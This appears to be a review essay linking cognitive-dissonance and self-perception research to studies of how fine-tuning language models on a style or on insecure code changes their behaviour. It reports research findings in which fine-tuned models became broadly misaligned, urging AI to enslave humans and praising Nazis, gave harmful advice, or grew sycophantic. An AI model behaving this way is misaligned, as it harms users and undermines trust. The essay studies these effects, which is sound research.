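Researchers gradually switched from varying how much they paid participants to varying how much choice they gave them. They told some participants to write an essay against their own views, and asked others to write one while stressing that they could refuse. Researchers expected people who felt free to refuse to experience more dissonance, because they had less of an excuse for what they wrote. This method, known as induced compliance, became the standard way to study dissonance theory.

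Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the induced-compliance effect with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their procedure on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had found a very large effect (d = 2.40) with ten people per condition. They fixed the main analyses in advance.

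Most laboratories measured students' attitudes at least a week before the experiment. In nearly all of them, two groups of students then had up to five minutes to list arguments for raising tuition fees at their own university, supposedly for a committee that would decide the matter. The experimenter simply told one group to begin, while the other heard that the task was voluntary, agreed to do it and signed a form. A third group also had a free choice, but suggested other topics for future committees to investigate. Everyone then rated their support for a fee increase from 1 to 9.

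| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Change in support | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued against own view, free choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued against own view, little choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote on a neutral subject, free choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Students who freely chose to argue for the policy ended up with almost the same attitudes as those given little choice (d = −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). Vaidis and colleagues therefore failed to replicate the classic effect. The interval is compatible with only a very small benefit of choice, and results didn't differ significantly between laboratories. Excluding students who had ignored the instructions made no real difference.

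This result is a serious problem for versions of dissonance theory that treat free choice as essential. It is also a problem for Bem's self-perception theory, although the replication was mainly meant to test dissonance theory. On Bem's account, people who follow an experimenter's order should learn less about their own attitudes from what they do than people who agree freely, because the order is an obvious outside cause.

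Supporters of dissonance theory objected that the students with "little" choice still felt fairly free, since their average rating of 4.44 was close to the middle of the scale. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, acknowledge that this was higher than in most earlier experiments, but they found nine studies with even higher ratings that still reported support for the theory. The manipulation also worked in relative terms, because the two groups differed by about two points in how free they felt. The objection is still reasonable, because nobody knows whether dissonance increases gradually with perceived choice or appears only above some threshold. Bem could defend his theory in the same way if the students with "little" choice felt free enough to hold themselves responsible.

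Another group of critics reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more. This is only weak evidence that choice matters because, as Sleegers and colleagues point out, students with strong views may have felt more pressured by the task and also been harder to persuade, which would produce the same correlation.

Students who freely argued for the policy, against their own view, were more favourable to it afterwards than those who wrote about a neutral subject (d = 0.26, interval 0.18 to 0.34). The neutral group had also become more favourable since the first questionnaire, so only about half of the one-point change in the first group can be due to arguing for the policy. The students who argued for it still hadn't become supporters of higher fees, as their average was only 2.60 out of 9.

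The result fits Festinger's original idea that inconsistency is what matters, with or without free choice. It also fits self-perception, since students could have inferred from their essays that they were less opposed than they had thought. But that explanation is strained, because students' average support started at about 1.6 out of 9. People who dislike a policy that much should have strong inner cues and little need to infer their attitude from their behaviour.

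Vaidis and colleagues give another argument against Bem's self-perception theory, which has no role for discomfort. Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those in the neutral group. Yet this discomfort may not have caused the change in attitude. Among students who freely argued for the policy, the more uncomfortable ones ended up less favourable to it. Controlling for discomfort also made the difference between the groups slightly larger, when it should have made it smaller if discomfort were responsible. However, Vaidis and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, and discomfort might have faded in students who had already changed their minds.

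A simpler explanation is that thinking up arguments is persuasive. Students who spent several minutes looking for good reasons to raise fees may have found some that convinced them. Festinger and Carlsmith describe two earlier studies by Irving Janis and Bert King in which people who improvised a speech against their own opinion changed their minds more than people who read out a prepared one while concentrating on its delivery. Working out what to say may therefore do more to change an attitude than performing the words.

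The replication tested only one method, and Sleegers and colleagues say that it doesn't disprove dissonance theory. But the older evidence for that method is too weak to outweigh the replication. They examined 104 earlier studies and found a median of 13.5 participants per condition. A comparison of two groups needs about 86 participants in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology. None of the earlier studies had that many, and none had registered its analysis plan in advance. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, discusses evidence from outside the laboratory, such as military conscription and fraternity hazing, where people do things far more demanding than typing for five minutes.

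### Acting extraverted

A trait such as extraversion is much closer to a disposition than an opinion about tuition fees is. The psychologist William Fleeson thinks of a trait as a distribution of behaviour. Most people are talkative at some times and quiet at others, and an extravert is talkative more often. On this view, a person who acts extraverted for an afternoon is doing something they already do occasionally. A lasting change in the trait would mean doing it more often without being told to.

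In a 2002 study, Fleeson and two colleagues asked students to record their behaviour and mood several times a day for two weeks. The students reported feeling better when they were acting more extraverted. Since a good mood might make people sociable, the researchers also ran a laboratory experiment in which they told students to act extraverted or introverted in group discussions. The students reported more positive feelings when acting extraverted.

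Rowan Jacques-Hamilton, Jessie Sun and Luke Smillie tested the effects of acting extraverted in everyday life in a 2019 randomised trial of 147 people. For one week, one group tried to act extraverted around other people, while the other tried to be unassuming, sensitive, calm and modest, so that both had a task to think about. The first group reported more positive emotion on average. But introverted participants gained less from acting extraverted and reported more tiredness, more negative emotion and a weaker sense of being themselves.

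In an experiment published in 2020, Seth Margolis and Sonja Lyubomirsky had more than 120 students spend one week being as talkative, assertive and spontaneous as they could, and another being deliberate, quiet and reserved. The students' well-being rose in the extraverted week and fell in the introverted one. The researchers had described both kinds of behaviour as beneficial, to avoid revealing which one they expected to work, but students may already have believed that being outgoing makes people happy.

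These experiments mainly measured how people felt while acting extraverted, although they are often cited as evidence that doing so can make people more extraverted. Feeling good might encourage someone to continue, and continuing might eventually change their habits. But an introvert who enjoys a talkative week and then goes back to quiet evenings at home hasn't acquired a new trait. The reports of tiredness and inauthenticity also count against a simple version of self-perception theory, because some participants evidently noticed that their behaviour didn't fit them and attributed it to the instructions.

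### Programmes for changing personality

Other researchers have tried to change people's traits, usually over several months. Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley followed students through two 16-week studies, published in 2015. Students who wanted to increase a trait tended to report modest increases in it. Concrete plans such as "if this happens, I will do that" helped more than vague goals.

In 2019 Hudson and three colleagues reported a 15-week study in which 377 students could choose small weekly challenges that matched the trait they wanted to develop. A student who wanted to be more extraverted might start by saying hello to a cashier. Students who completed more challenges reported larger changes in the trait, while accepting challenges without completing them didn't help. This fits the idea that behaviour itself changes traits, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign who completed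 the challenges, so more determined students may have completed more of them and also changed more for other reasons.

The largest of these trials, by Mirjam Stieger and colleagues (2021), enrolled 1,523 people in a three-month programme on a smartphone app. Participants chose a trait to increase or decrease, and most wanted to become less neurotic, more conscientious or more extraverted. A chatbot in the app coached them. The researchers randomly assigned some people to wait a month before starting, and these people changed less during that month than those already using the app.

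Over the whole programme, participants who wanted to increase a trait reported a change of d = 0.52, and those who wanted to decrease one reported a change of d = −0.58. Their friends, relatives and partners reported a smaller change in people trying to increase a trait (d = 0.35) and no statistically significant change in people trying to decrease one (d = −0.22). The changes were still present three months after the programme ended.

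The ratings by other people are particularly useful because self-reports measure this kind of change poorly. Someone who has spent three months practising being organised will probably describe themselves as organised on a personality questionnaire, whether they have become more organised or are only describing the exercise. They may also give that answer because they want the effort to have been worthwhile. According to self-perception theory, people describe themselves differently after behaving differently, so a new self-description can't establish that anything else has changed.

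Friends and relatives can't fully solve the problem, since they may know what the participant is trying to achieve and look for signs of it. The comparison with people on the waiting list also lasted only a month, so the results at three and six months have no randomised control group. The app prompted people to act differently, but it also had them reflect on themselves and taught them about personality, so the trial can't isolate the effect of acting out a trait. Still, six months is far longer than any effect found for posed facial expressions has lasted. These programmes offer the best human evidence that sustained practice might change a disposition, at least in people who want to change.

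### Saying is believing

In most of the experiments on attitudes, participants had to take a different side. In research on the "saying is believing" effect, speakers make a subtler change, describing the same facts more or less favourably to suit a listener.

In 1978 Tory Higgins and William Rholes had students read about a man called Donald, whose behaviour was ambiguous. For example, someone who rarely changes his mind could be persistent or stubborn. The students then described Donald to a person who supposedly either liked or disliked him, and they gave warmer descriptions to listeners who liked him. Their memories of the original text later shifted in the same direction as their descriptions, and so did their own opinions of Donald. Students who learned the listener's attitude but never wrote a description didn't show this shift.

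This is closer to a change of style than arguing for higher fees is, but it isn't purely a matter of tone, because "persistent" and "stubborn" can describe the same act and anyone choosing between them is also judging it. A student who has called Donald stubborn has already interpreted the evidence, and may later remember that interpretation instead of what they read.

Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and others have since repeated the finding and looked for its limits. In experiments published in 2005, German students adjusted their descriptions for both German and Turkish listeners, but their memories shifted only after they had written for a German one. The researchers concluded that speakers adopt what they say when they trust the listener's view and want to share it. In 2008 they reported that students who slanted their descriptions for other reasons, such as to earn money or entertain the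 listener, slanted them at least as much but showed no corresponding change in memory.

Like the payment in the $1 and $20 experiment, such motives give speakers an outside reason for what they said. But Higgins, Echterhoff and their collaborators have run much of this research, often with small groups of students. Since the induced-compliance effect failed to replicate across 39 laboratories, a large independent replication would be more informative than another variation on the original experiment.

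## Why training on a style could change more than the style

Fine-tuning a model on warm or foul-mouthed replies makes similar replies more likely. It is less obvious why the same training should affect whether the model corrects a user's mistake or gives safe advice. One view is that it should have little effect on these, because fine-tuning only selects a format and manner. Others expect wider changes because certain traits go together in human writing, because training examples are evidence about what kind of character the assistant is, or because any new training can make a model lose some of what it learned earlier.

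### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means turning the model into a useful assistant. On this view, the model can already write many kinds of text, and alignment teaches it to give a helpful answer rather than, for example, a sarcastic forum comment.

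If it is true, a small number of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 varied prompts, with replies all written in the style of a helpful assistant. People then compared its answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%.

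The training set also included 13 toxic or malicious requests, with replies that refused all or part of each request. After training, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Refusing to help is a behavior, so "format" here included more than tone.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) concluded in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. They fine-tuned models from three families on increasing numbers of examples. Errors of style and format levelled off after about 100 examples, but the models' reasoning kept improving with more. They also trained one version of a model on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths version 46.5%, yet GPT-4o, acting as the judge, chose the LIMA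 version's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the maths version's in 0.24%. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) adds that success with a few examples shows only that superficial methods work to a degree, not how much of alignment is superficial.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much information a model needs in order to do a task well. Given a model's weights θ, they define the complexity of a task T at performance δ as the length of the shortest program P that reaches that performance:

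C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The hypothesis then becomes that many complex tasks need only a short program once the program can use a pre-trained model. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found programs of 151 kilobytes or less that performed strongly on some tasks. However, getting the best performance from a model with only pre-training typically took programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training reduced that by several orders of magnitude, so it makes what the model has learned much easier to use.

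These tests measure capabilities, so they are only weak evidence that a model's dispositions haven't changed. A model could keep every fact it learned and still become less likely to state one that the user won't like. If pre-training has already taught a model to write both as a careful doctor and as a flatterer, a few kilobytes may be enough to switch it from one to the other.

### Traits that go together in human writing

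Pre-training strengthens any pattern that helps predict the next token, including patterns in how people behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people leave a factual mistake uncorrected in 70% of warm replies and 40% of neutral ones. A model that learns this pattern may leave mistakes uncorrected more often after fine-tuning makes it warm, even if nobody in the fine-tuning data made a factual mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues predicted for this reason that warm models would be less accurate.

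According to this correlation account, a model trained on a style also picks up whatever usually accompanies that style in human text. Swearing often appears with anger and insults, but also with jokes and with frank advice between friends, so the account's prediction is unclear until someone measures which associations are strongest.

The associations may also be weaker than they seem. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues point out in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) that someone can write formally at work and casually to friends without their values changing. A model trained on enough writing by such people should treat tone as a fairly poor guide to values. How much a reply reveals about its writer also depends on the situation, which simple correlations between words don't account for.

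### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model serving as an assistant is writing the lines of a character, whom they call the Assistant. To predict the next line of a story or an online argument, a model has to keep track of what the people in it want and believe. Pre-training therefore produces a model that can write lines for many different characters, and the Assistant is one more. The three researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they credit earlier researchers with the basic idea.

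In the persona selection model, pre-training supplies a probability distribution over possible Assistants, which might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each later training example raises the probability of characters who would give the example's response to its input, and lowers the probability of those who wouldn't. Training produces a new distribution rather than one fixed character, so the conversation can still shift the model's behaviour.

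To predict the side effects of a training example, a developer should ask what sort of person would give this reply to this request. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep the system prompt secret. The assistant could say that it doesn't know what the system prompt is, or that it can't share it. Both replies protect the secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the lie would make the assistant more willing to lie in general.

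Training assistants to seem emotionless raises a similar worry, because the model might treat the Assistant as a character who has feelings and is hiding them. If so, a flat, detached style could have side effects, just as a warm one could.

Some evidence for the persona selection model comes from training without example replies. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, Berglund et al. trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had never trained on German replies from Pangolin. This makes sense if the model had learned a fact about a character, but it is hard to explain as copying.

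Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant's character explains everything an AI assistant does, or that the model always stays in character.

### A worked example

The updating in the persona selection model follows Bayes' rule:

P(character | data) ∝ P(data | character) × P(character)

P(character) is the probability of the character before training. P(data | character) is the probability that the character would write the training replies. Each character's probability after training is the product of these two, divided by the total of the products across all characters so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

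Suppose a developer trains a model on helpful answers full of swearing. The Assistant could be a polite adviser, a kind one who swears, or a malicious one. The numbers below are invented.

| Character | Before training | Chance of writing a helpful, sweary reply | After one reply | After two replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite adviser | 90% | 1% | 19% | 0.4% |
| Foul-mouthed but kind | 6% | 60% | 77% | 99.1% |
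| Malicious | 4% | 5% | 4% | 0.5% |

After one reply, the product for the kind but foul-mouthed adviser is 0.06 × 0.60 = 0.036. The products for the polite and malicious advisers are 0.009 and 0.002, so the total is 0.047 and the kind but foul-mouthed adviser's share is 77%. The malicious adviser's probability hardly rises after the first reply and falls to almost zero after the second, because malicious people may swear but seldom give good advice.

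The result would be much worse if the replies contained no advice, such as greetings full of swearing. If the kind and malicious characters were each 60% likely to write such a greeting, and the polite one still 1% likely, one greeting would raise the probability of the malicious character from 4% to 35%. More greetings would rule out the polite adviser but wouldn't help distinguish the kind character from the malicious one, so the malicious character's probability would level off near 40%.

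On this account, whether training on swearing makes a model malicious depends on what else is in the replies and on what kinds of people swear in the pre-training text. For example, training on "Call an ambulance, you moron" would strengthen the malicious character more than training on "Call a bloody ambulance" would.

Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, and nobody can look up the probabilities inside a model. Someone could therefore choose the probabilities after seeing a result and make the account fit almost any outcome. The account is easier to test when it predicts that identical replies will have different effects in different contexts.

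### Erosion of earlier training

The remaining possibility is that training on a new style weakens the assistant's existing values, largely regardless of what the style means. Developers usually add these values after pre-training, and Minder and colleagues warn that this can leave them as a thin layer that later fine-tuning erodes. Neural networks trained on a new task often get worse at an old one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Training on replies in an unusual tone or format might do more of this damage because they are further from what the model would normally write.

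Minder and colleagues tested whether models learn values more deeply when training introduces them earlier. They inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of principles, into about 10% of the pre-training documents. Models that saw these reflections from the start of pre-training made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than models that saw them only near the end. The gap was about 4 percentage points for a small model and 19 for a larger one. This suggests that models can learn values less deeply when they are taught late, but it doesn't show that training on a style weakens those values.

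The accounts make different predictions about a model trained on helpful answers full of swearing. The table uses a broad reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis, as a claim about conduct as well as capabilities.

| Account | Trained on sweary answers | Tone-neutral control | Trained on the same answers, but the user asks for swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial alignment | Swears, but otherwise acts as before | Acts as before | Acts as before |
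| Correlation | Acquires whatever usually goes with swearing | Little change | Similar changes, unless the request brings other associations |
| Persona selection | Acts like the kind of person who would write such answers | Little change | Smaller changes |
| Erosion | Becomes less careful in general | Also becomes less careful | Also becomes less careful |

More than one of these processes could occur in the same model. In Wu and colleagues' study, the neutral replies considerably shifted the models' questionnaire answers, so "little change" is a simplification.

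### Insecure code and broad misalignment

The best-known test of these ideas used computer code instead of a style. It first appeared in a February 2025 preprint, and then with further experiments in a Nature article by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), *Training large language models on narrow tasks…*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant replied with code that had a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks of the same kind.

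The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. A second GPT-4o model graded each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology, and dangerous advice. When the researchers fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

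The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model and the questions. In the *Peer Review File* that Nature published with the article, an anonymous referee noted that models other than GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a second, preregistered set of questions only about 3% of the time or less. Betley and colleagues replied with much higher rates for GPT-4.1 on those questions, and argued that the existence of the effect matters more than its exact rate. The article also reports more misaligned answers when the evaluation questions asked for a reply in code form, so the change was broad but partly tied to the training format.

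Training a model on insecure code made it malicious even when no one asked for code. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) suggested that this happened because a malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to write insecure code, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. None of the examples showed the assistant behaving well in other situations, so nothing in the training counteracted this change.

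Adding such examples does help. The Nature article cites work in which at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared. According to the peer review file, though, 25% was enough when the bad examples were medical advice.

### When the user asked for insecure code

The most informative control used the same insecure code, but users explicitly asked for code with security flaws, for example because they were teaching a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. Evans described the result as "basically no misalignment". A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned either.

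The replies contained the same code, so their wording alone can't explain why one model became misaligned and the other didn't. The difference must come from the requests, or from what the requests and replies imply together. Giving flawed code to a beginner without warning them suggests bad intentions, while giving it to a teacher who wants an example is helpful. Betley and colleagues therefore proposed that the assistant's perceived intent during training causes the misalignment.

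A referee objected that this treats the model too much like a person, and suggested that the teaching requests might have contained strong, harmless cues that overrode the generalisation without the model perceiving any intent. Betley and colleagues answered that models also become misaligned after training on bad advice in other fields, and slightly more so when the advice is subtly wrong than when it is obviously wrong. This makes it unlikely that sinister words in the data caused the effect, but it doesn't rule out the referee's explanation of the teaching control.

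These positions may be closer than they seem. Nearly any assistant, kind or malicious, would provide flawed code if a teacher asked for it. In Bayes' rule, P(data | character) is then about the same for every character, so the probability of each character barely changes. The same effect can be described without characters, since a reply to which the model already assigns high probability requires little change to its weights. "Perceived intent" may be shorthand for how surprising the reply would be from a normal assistant.

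Another comparison changed only the speaker's label. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a conference poster, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned base models, which have had pre-training but no post-training. When the training data labelled the writer of insecure code "Assistant", 58.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 5.6% when the label was "User_2". For secure code, the figures were 2.6% and 1.6%. The persona selection model fits this result well, because bad code labelled as the assistant's is evidence about the Assistant, whereas bad code from an anonymous user may only mean that the user is a poor programmer.

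So a developer can't predict the side effects of style training by reading the replies alone. Training on cold, curt answers to people who asked for brevity may have a different effect from training on the same answers to people in distress. But undisclosed security flaws are harmful in a way that a harsh tone usually isn't, so these experiments don't show that a harmless style would cause misalignment. Woodruff's result with unpopular tastes is more relevant to that question.

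### Did the training only undo earlier safety training?

The referee also suspected that training on insecure code was undoing reinforcement learning from human feedback, the part of post-training that rewards replies people prefer. Other researchers had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so it might not be surprising if a narrow dataset weakened refusals everywhere.

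The strongest evidence that training on insecure code didn't simply remove the model's safeguards is a comparison with a jailbroken model, which researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken model complied with those requests but didn't give malicious answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model sometimes gave such answers, yet it still refused most explicitly harmful requests. Removing the safeguards should have made the two models behave more alike.

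The results for base models also count against the erosion of safety training as an explanation, since these models had none to lose. But these results are harder to interpret, because after training on code the base model answered every question with code, and Betley and colleagues had to place their questions inside a small web program. The referee objected that this was too similar to the training data. Betley and colleagues replied that many of the harmful answers had nothing to do with security flaws, but they still warn in the article against relying on the absolute rates.

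Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a misaligned model's good behaviour. This fits erosion if the model still retained most of its earlier training. It also fits the persona selection model, because good replies are evidence of a good character. Erosion is therefore still a plausible explanation for a general loss of care or accuracy after fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain well why a model would praise Nazis after training on insecure code and not after training on secure code.

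### Inoculation prompting and Bem's outside causes

The teaching control also suggests a way to prevent side effects. In inoculation prompting, developers keep the undesirable replies in the training data but change the prompts to request those replies or present them as acceptable. Marks and colleagues credit the method to two 2025 papers by Wichers et al. and Tan et al. They compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

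A developer could try this with a style by adding a line such as "this user enjoys swearing" to the training prompts. On the persona account, the swearing would then be weaker evidence about the assistant's character. But the model might also swear less with other users, which would be a drawback for developers who want the style everywhere.

The method resembles Daryl Bem's condition about outside causes. The teacher's request gives the assistant a reason other than malice to write insecure code, just as a $20 payment gave Festinger and Carlsmith's students a reason to call a dull task fun. When the situation helps explain the behaviour, we should infer less from it about the assistant or the students.

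The evidence for this kind of discounting now looks stronger in language models than in people. In Vaidis and colleagues' replication, having a free choice made almost no difference to students' attitudes. But the teaching request almost eliminated an effect that had appeared in 20% of GPT-4o's answers. The psychological theory therefore offers little support for the account of language models.

The analogy also fails more basically, because a weight update isn't self-observation. Bem's participant does something, notices having done it and draws a conclusion. In supervised fine-tuning, the model didn't write the insecure code it is trained on, and no step requires it to examine its own behaviour or compare it with an earlier attitude. Reinforcement learning is slightly closer, since the model produces the replies itself, but training still changes the weights directly, whether or not the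 model represents the behaviour as its own.

An outside cause also works differently in training. Bem's participants take a payment into account because they believe it influenced them. A line in a training prompt never influenced whoever wrote the replies, and it may describe a user who doesn't exist. The line matters only because it changes which replies the model is already likely to produce.

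### Evidence that fits the persona account less well

*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models take on traits from characters in the stories they train on. This is unexpected if a request can explain away bad behaviour. Asking the assistant for a story should then explain away the bad behaviour of the story's characters, since a kind author can write a spiteful character.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of the stories, the helper responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The fine-tuned model later gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice after insults 0.9% of the time.

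In another experiment, a different model became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks after training on stories in which a character's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets. The character never stated this dislike and gave good advice about spreadsheets.

*Story Imprinting* notes that these results may conflict with the persona selection model, because the characters were human and the assistant was only telling a story about them. A defender could reply that the requests for a story don't explain the spite or the spreadsheets, which they didn't mention. Models also copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones, perhaps because they learned something about how helpful people in general behave and applied it to the Assistant. That would be closer to the correlation account, with similarity between characters determining what spreads.

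A second difficulty is that training can make a model misaligned even when people can see no sign of bad character in the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers, then discarded every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Either that model detected patterns that people can't see, or its weights changed for reasons unrelated to what the text suggests about its author.

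In experiments on style, researchers often have one model rewrite the replies on which they train another. Those replies might carry the rewriting model's traits as well as the intended tone, even if a careful reader finds nothing wrong. A tone-neutral control better separates the effects of the two if the same model has also rewritten the control replies.

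## Models trained to sound warm

Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to sound warm. On average, the models then made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with users who were wrong. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, repeated the training with a tone-neutral control and blamed the training conversations instead of the warmth. The two teams' conclusions conflict, but their results conflict less because they used different controls, models and tests.

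### How the models became warm

The conversations came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 chats with ChatGPT that users had donated. Ibrahim and colleagues drew equal numbers from six categories of request: factual, creative, technical, advice, refused by ChatGPT, and miscellaneous. They included refusals so that training wouldn't teach the models to comply with everything. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four models with public weights (Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and Mistral-Small) on the rewritten conversations. The numbers in the names are billions of weights.

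The researchers tracked warmth with an automatic score that measures how much more probable a reply is after a phrase like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". The score rose quickly during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with the version trained for two passes.

The warmth score is a crude measure. Shi and colleagues had people rate individual replies for empathy, and the score ranked two replies to the same question in the same order as those ratings only 31% of the time, mainly because it tended to rate curt, neutral replies above empathetic ones. But Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate the models' replies, and the raters found the trained models warmer than the originals.

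### More errors, especially with sad or mistaken users

The models answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), plus 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. They answered in free text, as a chatbot would. The researchers reworded the medical questions to sound like a user asking about a relative.

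Before warmth training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks. After training, they were 8.6 percentage points higher on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after the researchers controlled for the model and the question set.

The researchers then added remarks to the questions. In some versions the user was sad, angry or happy. In others the user felt close to the model, admired it or gave it orders. In the rest, the user had a lot or very little at stake. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

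Users also sometimes suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France, and the warm models then made 11 points more errors than the originals. In the 2025 preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues report a gap of 7.6 points across the same contexts when users stated no belief. Only the remaining 3.4 points came from the warm models' greater sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy.

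The averages also hide large differences between models. The table uses the preprint's figures, which differ slightly from those in the final article.

| Model | Accuracy lost on plain questions (points) | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
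| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Sadness made the gap much wider for three models but narrower for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, so the widening isn't a general feature of warm models. The 10 to 30 point rise in errors reported in the article's abstract fits the worse cases in this table much better than the typical ones.

Some of the warm models' errors did not involve agreeing with the user. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked, without expressing a view, whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic. The original model said yes and called the evidence overwhelming. The warm model replied that there were "lots of differing opinions", and that some people believed the landings were real while others had doubts.

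### Could something other than warmth explain the errors?

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Scores barely changed, except that Llama-8B fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did.

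Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But after the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still raised the error rate by 6.99 points.

Except on the disinformation questions, the researchers left out cases where a model declined to answer, which could have introduced a small bias. The original Llama-70B declined 633 of about 14,000 medical questions, while the warm version declined 50. Llama-8B changed in much the same way. If the warm models attempted hard questions that the originals had skipped, their error rates would have risen even if none of their answers got worse. However, the two models that lost the most accuracy on plain questions, Qwen-32B and Mistral-Small, declined medical questions slightly more often after warmth training.

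The researchers also asked for warmth in a system prompt instead of training for it, which had weaker and less consistent effects. In the preprint's figures, Qwen-32B lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief, but Llama-70B gained 4.4 and 0.5 points respectively.

### The cold control

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any change of style would have caused errors by fine-tuning Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on cold versions of the same conversations, with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the model and condition. The cold models were consistently more accurate than the warm ones, and 79% of the differences were statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth specifically causes the drop in accuracy.

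The cold control also helps rule out factual mistakes in the rewritten data as the cause of the warm models' errors. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If the warm rewriting had introduced false facts, the cold replies should have contained most of them too, but the models trained on those replies stayed accurate.

But a cold style isn't neutral, and it might itself improve accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning on these conversations lowers a model's accuracy by 7 points whatever the tone, and that learning to be direct raises it by 7 points. The cold model would then match the original and the warm model would score 7 points lower, even though warmth had done no harm. Cold training raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions by 7 points, which is some reason to take this possibility seriously.

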